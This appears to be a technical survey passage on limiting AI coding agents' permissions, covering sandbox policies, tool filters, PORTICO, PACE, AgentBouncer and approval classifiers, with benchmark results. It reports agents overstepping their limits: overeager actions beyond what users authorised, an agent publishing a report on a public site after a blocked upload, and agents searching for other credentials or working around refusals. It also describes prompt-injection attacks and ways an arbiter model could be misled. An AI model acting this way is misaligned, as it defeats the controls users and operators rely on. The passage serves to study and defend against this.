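The count treats a step with downloads open as no worse than a step with exports open, and it doesn't account for the agent's memory. If the agent reads salary records at step 2 and gets network access at step 3, it can send out what it remembers even if it can no longer read the records. Downloading packages before the agent sees anything confidential is therefore safer. During set-up, the user could also let the agent read only the file that lists the required packages, so that the 8 steps of overlap expose nothing sensitive.

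### Allow, ask or deny in Qubes OS

Qubes OS, a desktop operating system that runs a user's programs in separate virtual machines, uses rules to open channels selectively. The rules are stored in a privileged virtual machine called dom0, outside the machines they restrict. Each rule specifies a source, a destination and an action, which can be allow, ask or deny.

Qubes OS's *RPC policies* works through a policy for copying files, in which the user has tagged some virtual machines "work":

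| Rule | From | To | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A work machine | No destination named | Ask |
| 2 | A work machine | A work machine | Allow |
| 3 | A work machine | Any machine | Deny |
| 4 | Any machine | A work machine | Deny |
| 5 | Any machine | Any machine | Ask |

The system checks the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches, so rule 2 lets work machines exchange files even though rule 3 alone would forbid it. Under rule 1, the user picks a destination from a list of only the machines the policy permits, so they can't accidentally send a work file to a private machine.

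According to Qubes OS's *Qrexec*, the system refuses any request that matches no rule. *90 default.policy*, a copy of the default rules, sets file copying to "ask" and connections to another machine's network ports to "deny", with a warning that the connection service is dangerous. These defaults make sense because a user can judge one file copy more easily than everything that might pass through an open connection.

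An "allow" rule lasts until somebody changes the policy, while approving an "ask" prompt normally covers one call. Qubes OS also has a folder for temporary rules that it empties when the computer restarts, which suits rules about disposable virtual machines. An older version, described in Qubes OS's *Qrexec v2 (deprecated)*, had a "Yes to All" button that added a permanent rule allowing every later call of the same kind between the same two machines. The user had to run a command to remove the rule, so someone who clicked the button to copy a dozen files in one afternoon could easily have left the channel open for years.

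An operator could use similar rules for an agent's virtual machine. For example, they could allow files in from the project's machine, require approval before files go out, and deny all other connections. But these rules depend on which machines are involved, not on the reason for the request, so a rule that allows an export at step 39 of the payslip job also allows one at step 3. To distinguish between the two, the system needs information about what the task requires.

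### Letting the model choose its tools at the start

An early approach was to ask the model itself which tools it needed. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that combines 97 tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. It includes several defences, including the tool filter, which takes this approach.

With the filter described in *ToolFence* (2026), the model first receives the user's task, the full list of tools and an instruction to return only the names of the relevant ones. The agent then does the task with those tools. The model chooses the tools before it reads any emails or web pages, so instructions hidden in them can't influence the choice.

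On AgentDojo the filter did well for such a simple method. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) calculated results from AgentDojo's published logs for gpt-4o on 76 tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| A classifier that looks for injected text | 7.9% | 42.1% |
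| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The agent completed 67.1% of tasks without a defence, so the filter did not measurably reduce its ability to do ordinary work. Attacks still succeeded 40.2% of the time with another of AgentDojo's defences, which marks untrusted text with special symbols.

The filter can't stop an attack that uses only tools the task needs. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and in one attack, the agent receives an instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible. Both use the payment tool, so only a check on the recipient, like Progent's, can distinguish them.

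*Least-Privilege Auditing* gives some idea of how much such checks add. Its own list of permitted tools let through 9.6% of attacks, and its full audit of the calls let through 2.0%. These figures come from replaying recorded sessions, in which an agent can't look for a way around a block, so the paper doesn't claim to beat the tool filter.

The filter can also remove tools that the task needs. In *NOMOS* (2026), a rerun of the filter on part of AgentDojo let 11.8% of attacks through and reduced task completion from 79.2% to 58.3%. *NOMOS* attributes this loss to the filter deciding once for the whole task instead of for each call. The paper's own method, which checks each call, reduced task completion by 8.3 percentage points. The rerun covered only 16 tasks, three times each, so different tasks could explain why the filter did worse here than in the published logs.

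AgentDojo hardly tests this second weakness, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require this. For example, an agent that is buying something may find that the shop has emailed the user a one-time code. The filter may have already removed the email tool, because the request to buy didn't mention email.

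| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, tool filter | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |

The low attack rates are weak evidence of security, since an agent that can't do the user's task usually can't do the attacker's either. Using better models didn't help, because the filter also ruined the three stronger models' results.

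Progent, which can change its rules during a task, completed 6.7% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li, Wen and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions among so many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. The researchers made the test harder by telling the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. In practice, an agent could explain that it needs the code from the email, and the user could let it read the email.

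The filter may hinder coding agents less. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes adding it to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The filter stopped many attacks but not all, and the agent still produced a patch every time, though that doesn't show the patches worked. A coding agent also usually keeps its shell, so the filter removes less of what it can do.

Even a filter that chooses perfectly leaves each tool it selects available for the whole task. In the payslip job, it could remove an email tool, but the four necessary channels would stay open for a total of 160 channel-steps.

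### Taking permissions back

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses permissions that an agent keeps after the reason for them has gone. The paper's system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools. For each task, it follows a written contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later, what ends each extra permission, and what is always forbidden.

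In his main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, the tests for that file and the command that runs them.
2. It tries to read some notes about packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract never allows this.
3. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO creates temporary passes, called handles, for reading and editing that file.
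4. The agent reads and edits the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the list of actions the model sees.
6. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO relies on tests it started itself, events from the program that manages the workflow, or a logged-in person to establish that a stage is complete. The model can't keep or end a permission by announcing this itself.

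To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. In ten runs, both versions completed every task and stayed within the contract. The agent later tried to reuse old permissions, ten times to reread a file and, in six further cases, to make a forbidden write. The comparison version allowed all 16 attempts and PORTICO allowed none.

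These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that can't revoke permissions can't reject one for being old. They show that PORTICO's mechanism works, but they don't measure how often an attacker would benefit from a leftover permission.

On 37 ordinary coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 180 of 185 runs (97%) with a fixed allowlist and 161 (87%) with PORTICO. It completed only 21% when PORTICO gave it no way to request permissions beyond its initial ones, so the ability to request more recovered most of the lost work. PORTICO kept every run within its contract, compared with 92% for the allowlist.

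In 17 other scenarios, the researcher placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. The agent broke the contract in every run with full access, 86% of runs with a coarse sandbox, 82% with a fixed allowlist and none with PORTICO. The same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what counted as a violation, so the zero shows that PORTICO followed the contract but not whether the contract was right.

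Revocation can come too early on real projects. PORTICO completed all 14 tasks in the main test on public Python projects. In additional runs with other models, it completed only 31 of 42, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission before the agent had finished or offered no trusted way to renew it, and some models didn't make a new request.

Somebody also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. A company that runs the same kind of update every week could reuse one contract, but for a developer who asks for something different every few minutes, writing a contract might take longer than doing the task.

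### Permissions that depend on where data came from

PORTICO limits which files an agent can use at a given moment but doesn't track what happens to their contents. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks where the data in each call came from as well as what the call would do.

They argue that some decisions have to wait until the agent calls a tool. For example, an email skill's code might send whatever text the model gives it. A harmless version of the skill instructs the model to fill in a fixed template, while a malicious version instructs it to copy a password from its context. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell the two versions apart. Just before the email is sent, however, the system has access to the text, the recipient and what the agent has read.

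PACE works in four steps:

1. It freezes the proposed call so that nothing can change during the check. It then records where each argument came from, such as the user, the host or an untrusted web page.
2. It makes two checks. One looks for a path from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe action. The other compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request. These permissions can limit the purpose, the resource, the arguments, the budget and the expiry time, and nothing the model writes can create or widen one.
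3. It allows, changes or blocks the call.
4. It records what happened, so that the next check can take it into account.

In the payslip job, a package download based only on the user's request and the project's trusted list would pass the first check. If the package name came from a web page, PACE would have a record of the path from untrusted data to the network. If the name contained a salary record, PACE could detect that too, even after some kinds of encoding, but it might miss a record the model had paraphrased, translated or split.

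The system in the experiments is less strict than the one in the paper's proofs. The strict version never undoes a block that the path check requires. The tested version can let a blocked call through if the permission check approves it, and it can apply certain repairs to a call without checking the result again. The mathematical guarantees therefore don't cover everything the tested version did.

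Li, Wang and colleagues ran PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, the most successful type of attack worked every time without a defence and 8.1% of the time with PACE, while task completion fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. On AgentDyn, where the tool filter had failed badly, PACE reduced successful attacks from 19.5% to zero, and task completion fell from 74.8% to 73.6%. Its weakest result was on a version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded, down from 50.5%.

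The researchers also compared PACE with AgentDojo's tool filter on a benchmark called MSB. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the worst type of attack succeeded 98.8% of the time without a defence, 52.5% with the filter and 3.8% with PACE. The filter may have done badly because it relies on tool descriptions, which an attacker can write.

PACE appears to reduce task completion much more in a separate experiment on 1,167 cases, which used a smaller Qwen model. The agent completed 66.7% of the AgentDyn tasks in this set without a defence and 33.3% with PACE. Li, Wang and colleagues note that this set has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark. But the undefended agent did about as well on both, so the tasks in the smaller set were harder for PACE in particular. Until somebody explains the difference, it is hard to rely on the claim that PACE lowers task completion by at most three percentage points.

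The same experiment tested the two checks separately. In the AgentDojo cases, each check alone stopped every attack. The agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks with the origin check, down from 76.8%, and 64.6% with the permission check. Most of PACE's protection seems to come from comparing effects with the user's request. Following the data adds a theoretical guarantee, but the experiment found no security benefit unique to the full combination.

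A program then searched for new attacks that would achieve 30 goals outside the user's permissions. It succeeded on 21 without PACE and on none with it. With only 30 goals, the true success rate with PACE could be as high as about 11%, and the search didn't test attacks that stay within the user's permissions.

### Judging each file access against the task

PACE depends on an accurate list of what each tool does, which is hard to provide for a shell or for a tool that secretly does something extra. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks system calls instead, much as Sandlock does, but uses a language model to judge calls that no fixed rule covers.

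The main example in the AgentBouncer paper is a tool that checks whether a patch is valid but also deletes a system file containing password data. A monitor that inspects only the tool call detects nothing wrong. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion request, and the agent still finishes its task.

For each system call, AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a matching entry in a list of fixed rules, and then for an earlier approval that covers the surrounding folder. If it finds none of these, it asks a model called the arbiter whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The arbiter denies anything unsafe, however necessary it seems. If the need is unclear, the arbiter has to be more certain that the access is safe.

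AgentBouncer can therefore allow an action for one task and refuse it for another. For example, it lets the agent edit the shell's start-up file if the user asked to add a folder to the list of folders the shell searches for programs, but not if the user asked for a change to a README.

Joos and Pradel combined real software bugs with 340 attacks, which they hid in the task text, a tool, a script already on the machine or the project's own tests. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%. Without an attack, the agent fixed 72.9% of the bugs with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, a difference too small to mean much. AgentBouncer added about 47 seconds to a task that normally took a minute, and less than half a cent in model fees.

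They also removed the arbiter and refused everything that the fixed rules didn't allow. No attacks succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.2% of the bugs because it couldn't write to the project. A developer could easily add a rule that allows those writes, but it is much harder to write rules in advance for every file that every future task might need.

An average task produced 28,167 decisions, but only about 8 reached the arbiter model. Fixed rules settled 96.7%, and earlier approvals settled nearly all the rest. Without these shortcuts, a one-minute task would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13.

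The shortcuts also make permissions last longer. An approval holds for the rest of the run, and the arbiter can extend it to a whole folder or web address. In one case, the arbiter let a harmless search read a file about the computer's processor and extended the approval to the whole `/sys` folder, where Linux presents system information. A malicious tool later read a different file there without another check. That file wasn't very sensitive, and such errors accounted for only 2 of the 36 successful attacks. But in the payslip job, if the arbiter first approved a download at step 3 and extended that approval to the whole package service, the channel would be open for 38 steps instead of 6.

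Most of the other successful attacks involved actions that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell start-up file also succeeded, because the arbiter receives a program's request to write to the file but not the content to be written.

### Can the model that judges necessity be misled?

An attacker who can persuade the agent that it needs a file might also persuade the arbiter. How easy that is depends on what the arbiter reads.

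| System | What makes the decision | What the decision depends on | When a permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | The agent's model, once | The user's task and the tool descriptions | When the task ends |
| PORTICO | A program that follows a contract | The contract and trusted events | At a trusted event, such as passing tests |
| PACE | A program that follows rules | The user's request, the origin of the data and a description of each tool's effects | PACE checks again at every call |
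| AgentBouncer | Fixed rules, then a model | The user's task, the agent's explanation, the tool call and the system call | When the run ends |

AgentBouncer hides tool output from the arbiter, so text on a web page can't reach the arbiter directly. But the arbiter reads the user's task and the agent's explanation of what it is doing, and hidden instructions can affect both. Attacks that included text in the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for those that didn't.

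Most of the extra attacks that succeeded weren't clearly harmful. In one test, the task text described a planted script as a compulsory check, but the arbiter still refused to let it overwrite cloud credentials. A good excuse can make an action look necessary, but it is harder to make stealing or destroying credentials look safe.

That is encouraging but not conclusive. The injected text was meant to get the agent to run a command. An attacker who knew about the arbiter could write text to deceive it, or divide a theft into steps that each look harmless. AgentBouncer had already allowed some attacks that consisted of a single harmless-looking step.

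Systems without a judging model can fail in other ways. PORTICO inherits any mistake in its contract. PACE, like Progent, trusts the user's request, so it might have treated the theft in Anthropic's February exercise as authorised. AgentBouncer would have been more likely to block it, because it judges safety separately from the user's instructions.

It seems best to let a model decide only within limits it can't change. AgentBouncer supports fixed denials, which reject a request before it reaches the arbiter. An operator could use them for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the agent's own settings, and leave the unpredictable files to the arbiter. Joos and Pradel didn't use these denials in their tests, to avoid tailoring the system to known attacks, so a carefully configured installation might do better than 10.6%.

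### Does loading tools on demand restrict access?

An agent connected to many services may have hundreds of tools. Their descriptions take up space in the prompt and make it harder for the model to choose the right tool. Some harnesses therefore show the model only a few tools and give it a way to search for others. They load the description of another tool only when the agent asks for it.

If the harness loads whatever tool the agent requests, loading tools on demand doesn't enforce least privilege, even though the agent starts with few tools and adds others as it needs them. A hidden instruction to send an email can lead the agent to search for the email tool first. AgentDojo's tool filter, by contrast, removes tools for the whole task, so the agent can't get them back.

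The closest measurement comes from Santos-Grueiro, who tested whether changing which actions the model can see matters when the permission checks stay the same. One version of PORTICO showed the model only the actions currently available. Another showed it a much broader set but carried out only those that PORTICO's rules permitted. In 20 runs each, neither version carried out a forbidden action, and each completed 5 tasks. The model made 67 forbidden attempts with the narrow view and 84 with the broad one. In a smaller test on other tasks, it made more forbidden attempts with the narrow view (48) than with the broad one (39).

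Hiding actions therefore had no consistent effect even on what the model tried to do, while the checks stopped every forbidden attempt. A third version, with the broad view and looser checks, completed all 20 runs, but 5 went outside the contract, and it carried out 10 forbidden actions. These were small tests with one model, and they hid files and actions instead of loading tool descriptions, so they don't show whether loading on demand helps a model choose better.

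Loading tools on demand can restrict what an agent does if the harness checks each request to load a tool against the task and refuses calls to tools it hasn't loaded. Without the second check, a model that knows or guesses a tool's name could still call it. An operator can test both checks by connecting a harmless tool that the task doesn't need. The first test is to tell the agent to call the tool by name without loading it, and the second is to put an instruction to find and load the tool in a web page the agent will read. If either attempt works, loading on demand saves space in the prompt but doesn't limit what the agent can do.

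## Who decides when the agent asks for more access?

At step 25 of the payslip job, the agent finds it needs another library, but the download channel closed after set-up. Whether the channel reopens could depend on the user, a fixed policy, a second model, or limits an administrator set before the job began.

| Decider | What the decision can draw on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at each request | What they wanted, and facts recorded nowhere on the computer | They approve without reading, or can't tell what a command does |
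| A fixed policy | Names, paths and destinations | Nobody foresaw the request, or somebody wrote the rule too broadly |
| A second model | The user's words and the proposed action | It mistakes a vague request for permission, or misleading text sways it |
| An administrator, beforehand | Which systems and data the organisation can't afford to lose | They don't know the task, so a limit may block good work or miss a danger |

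### The user at each request

Claude Code originally asked the user before every write, shell command and network connection. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people give each prompt less attention as they see more of them.

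A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless. If one permission prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous command when one appears. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

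Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was using the study to promote an alternative to approval prompts. But manual approval would be dependable only if real users were far more careful than these testers.

A sandbox removes the need for most permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced them by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 now sees 16. The remaining requests are probably harder to judge, because the routine ones are gone.

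Users also reduce the number of prompts themselves, in less safe ways. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole script interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found similar rules among users at OpenAI. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

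### Rules written beforehand

A fixed policy isn't subject to fatigue or to persuasion by hidden instructions, but it can only check a request against rules written in advance. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command that cleans and rebuilds a project. The cleaning step might delete old build files in one project but the source code and Git history in another. A rule that matches the command's text can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a person or model that reads only the command.

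The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the agent's command before a model decides whether to allow it. Caper gives the model a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted and the secrets it read. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

On a benchmark where ordinary-looking commands start harmful tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3–94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a second benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems. However, an email or payment sent during a trial run can't be undone. Caper keeps the network off during the trial, so the model sees an attempted connection but not what the outside service would have done.

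An administrator's rules are also fixed, but users can't change them. NVIDIA, for example, recommends company-wide lists of forbidden files and destinations. An administrator may know, when the user doesn't, that a server holds everyone's payroll records, but won't know that today's job needs one more library. Administrators are therefore better able to write a few firm prohibitions than a detailed list of permissions.

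### A second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and narrow rules can allow other actions. A classifier model checks the remaining actions and decides whether to block them. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them.

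The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, then a slower check reconsiders what the filter blocked. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

- It wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees.
- It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised.
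- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode improves on skipping permissions altogether but doesn't replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

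In the study with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers approved nearly everything and caught only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

Vague requests are much harder to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the target or scope unclear, for tasks such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 actions wrongly let through never reached the classifier, because Claude Code's rules had already allowed them.

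The researchers chose hard cases and used a model, with human checks, to label the actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The 81.0% figure therefore isn't an estimate for everyday work, but the 17% figure may be optimistic for someone who gives vague instructions.

*Auto-review* says the reviewing model in OpenAI's equivalent for Codex typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and tool results. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can check whether a job number came from a database or the agent invented it. But an attacker's text can also reach it. AgentBouncer's judge is a compromise, since it reads the agent's explanation but no tool results.

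Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and that testers still found ways to mislead it. We can't tell from this figure and Anthropic's 83% which reviewer is better, because the companies used different tests.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before he believes the problem is solved. The result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off.

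### What small error rates mean over a long job

Suppose a job needs 200 harmless commands that all go to the classifier, and each has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 200 pass is

$$(1 - 0.004)^{200} \approx 0.45$$

So more than half of such jobs would meet at least one wrong refusal. Now suppose the agent attempts five overeager actions, and the classifier misses each with probability 17%. The chance that at least one gets through is

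$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^5 \approx 0.61$$

Anthropic also published the error rates of the fast filter alone, which show what the second stage gains and loses:

| | Benign actions wrongly blocked | Chance that 200 needed commands all pass | Overeager actions missed | Chance that at least one of five gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | Almost zero | 6.6% | 29% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 45% | 17% | 61% |

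With the fast filter alone, the user would see about 17 wrong refusals in 200 commands. They might well turn the checks off, which would remove the benefit of the lower miss rate.

In practice, the classifier's errors are not fully independent. If it misreads one sentence as consent, it will probably misread it again for the next four actions. When errors cluster at the same average rate, fewer jobs have any error, but those that do tend to have several. Wrong refusals can cluster too. An agent that retries a wrongly blocked command in slightly different words may well be blocked again, so the chance that three particular commands in a row are wrongly blocked can be higher than the roughly one in 16 million that independence implies.

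The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses among 52 actions. That sample is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%, which would put the 61% anywhere from 38% to 83%. Most jobs probably contain far fewer than five overeager actions, but the calculation shows why a classifier shouldn't be the only safeguard between an agent and, say, a production database.

### What a request should contain

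A good request specifies the resource, the reason and the duration. For the payslip job, the agent might ask to download one named library from the company's package service because the new layout needs it, with access ending when the download finishes. A request for "network access to fix the build" would leave the decider to guess which resource the agent needs and for how long.

The harness should take the resource named in a permission request from the actual tool call, since the agent's description could be wrong. A draft of the Agent Client Protocol (2026), an interface between agents and code editors, separates the subject of the request from the wording of the prompt. This makes it easier for an editor to show the real target even when the explanation is misleading.

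The agent has to supply the reason for its request, so the reason is the least reliable part of it. Zed requires a reason and advises users to check that it makes sense before approving. A bad reason justifies refusing the request, but approval should depend on more than a good one. Karliner argues in his SC Media column that a model's conclusion that an action would help can't authorise it. An agent that reconciles invoices might conclude that it should change a supplier's bank details, but the surrounding software has to enforce separate authorisation for that change.

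Whoever decides should also be able to grant less than the agent asked for. *Add request permissions tool* (Mousseau, 2026) describes a Codex tool that lets the agent ask for more permissions while it works. The program that receives the request can grant some of the requested permissions without granting all of them.

If nobody answers, the system should refuse. When Codex's reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes how requests in Cortex Code, another coding agent, produce an error if the developer hasn't connected anything to answer the agent's questions.

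### How coding agents handle requests

| Agent | What needs a decision | Who or what decides | How long an approval can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, by default | Editing outside the workspace, using the network or leaving the sandbox | The user | One request, the session, or until someone changes a saved rule |
| Codex with Auto-review | The same kinds of request | A second model | The action under review |
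| Claude Code in auto mode | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | A classifier | The action under review, though narrow saved rules still apply |
| Zed | Access outside the sandbox | The user | One action, the conversation, or always |

Codex separates what the sandbox permits from when the agent must ask. Auto-review changes who answers the agent's requests but not the sandbox. An operator can also tell Codex never to ask, and it must then work within the existing limits. That suits an automated job that only reads files.

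In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a request to run a shell command can include the command, its folder, a reason and, in an experimental version, the extra access it needs. For network access, the user should see the destination and protocol, because these may not be clear from the command. Codex can group waiting requests to the same destination into one prompt.

Codex always asks before using a connected tool that labels itself destructive, though a malicious tool could leave the label out.

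Both companies tell the model when to refuse. OpenAI's policy allows low- and medium-risk actions if no rule forbids them, requires sufficient user authorisation for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. Anthropic's classifier is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can still switch to another mode or run the command by hand, so an organisation that wants an absolute ban needs to enforce it elsewhere.

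### Should one approval cover later violations?

NVIDIA recommends that users approve every instance of an action that would otherwise break the isolation rules. It says that approving an action once and letting it run repeatedly "is not an adequate control". The risk can change even when the action looks the same. For example, a user might let an agent connect to a file-sharing site to download a font. If the agent later reads salary records, the same approval would let it upload them to that site.

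However, the payslip job needs 78 grants if each covers a single call. That is well past the point at which Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. Asking a person to approve every call could make them less likely to give the important requests any attention.

NVIDIA's advice is easier to follow if few actions need an exception. It suggests allowing normal work inside the project and specific operations that the job is known to need, then refusing everything else unless the user approves it case by case. OpenAI similarly advises operators using Auto-review to adjust the boundary if too many routine actions need review. A rule for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, is narrow enough, but a rule for every command that starts with `python` is too broad.

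In the payslip job, the user or administrator could allow downloads from the company's package service throughout set-up. The request at step 25 would then be an exception, and its approval should cover only that library. An upload would need its own approval, even to the same service.

A second model can check every request without tiring, and in Anthropic's study its block rate stayed the same throughout long sessions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Having a model handle frequent checks and a person handle rare exceptions seems a reasonable way to follow NVIDIA's advice, as long as fixed limits still guard against the worst outcomes.

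### What the agent does after a refusal

Capable agents often look for a workaround when something blocks them. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the publication. In another case, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Anthropic lists such searches among the actions auto mode should block.

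Unexplained refusals can also waste a lot of work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions that the agents learned of only from ordinary error messages. The strictest setting limited network access, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights. Compared with unrestricted runs, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

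The extra failures came mostly from agents that ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions. Few agents stopped early, although seven tasks were impossible under the strictest rules. An agent with a clear way to say "I can't do this without administrator rights" might have saved time and money. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test clearer messages, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

When the reviewer refuses a request, Codex tells the agent why and instructs it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue by a substantially safer method, or stop and ask the user. Codex also tells the agent whether the reviewer refused or ran out of time, since a timeout doesn't show that the action was unsafe. Progent's default message, by contrast, encourages the agent to try other tools.

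In OpenAI's internal use, agents found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven of those. The agent then continued safely in four cases and asked the user in the other three. These numbers don't show whether the seven refusals were right.

The agent also needs a limit on retries after a refusal. Auto-review stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. If no user is present, Claude Code ends a run started from the command line. Scheduled cloud runs wait until somebody opens the session and answers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

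A user who disagrees with Codex's reviewer can approve one exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This gives the agent a legitimate way to proceed without opening the channel to other actions.

An instruction not to work around a refusal only helps if the model follows it, so operators still have to close the other routes. They also have to check that those routes are closed, by blocking something the agent needs and watching what it tries next.

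### Questions the user can answer

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking a design, so the figures don't show that they would spot a dangerous plan. But people seem to engage more with a description of the work than with individual commands.

Anthropic gives the example of an office worker, who shouldn't have to judge a command that finds and deletes every file ending in `.tmp`. The worker could answer "Delete these 14 temporary files from the Reports folder?" if the harness worked out which files the command would delete. When a decision needs expertise that the typical user lacks, Anthropic recommends that administrators set an absolute boundary that is always on.

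Experienced users still need a boundary around the agent. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This can be enough for edits they can undo, but it isn't enough for a leak, because they can't take back the leaked data.
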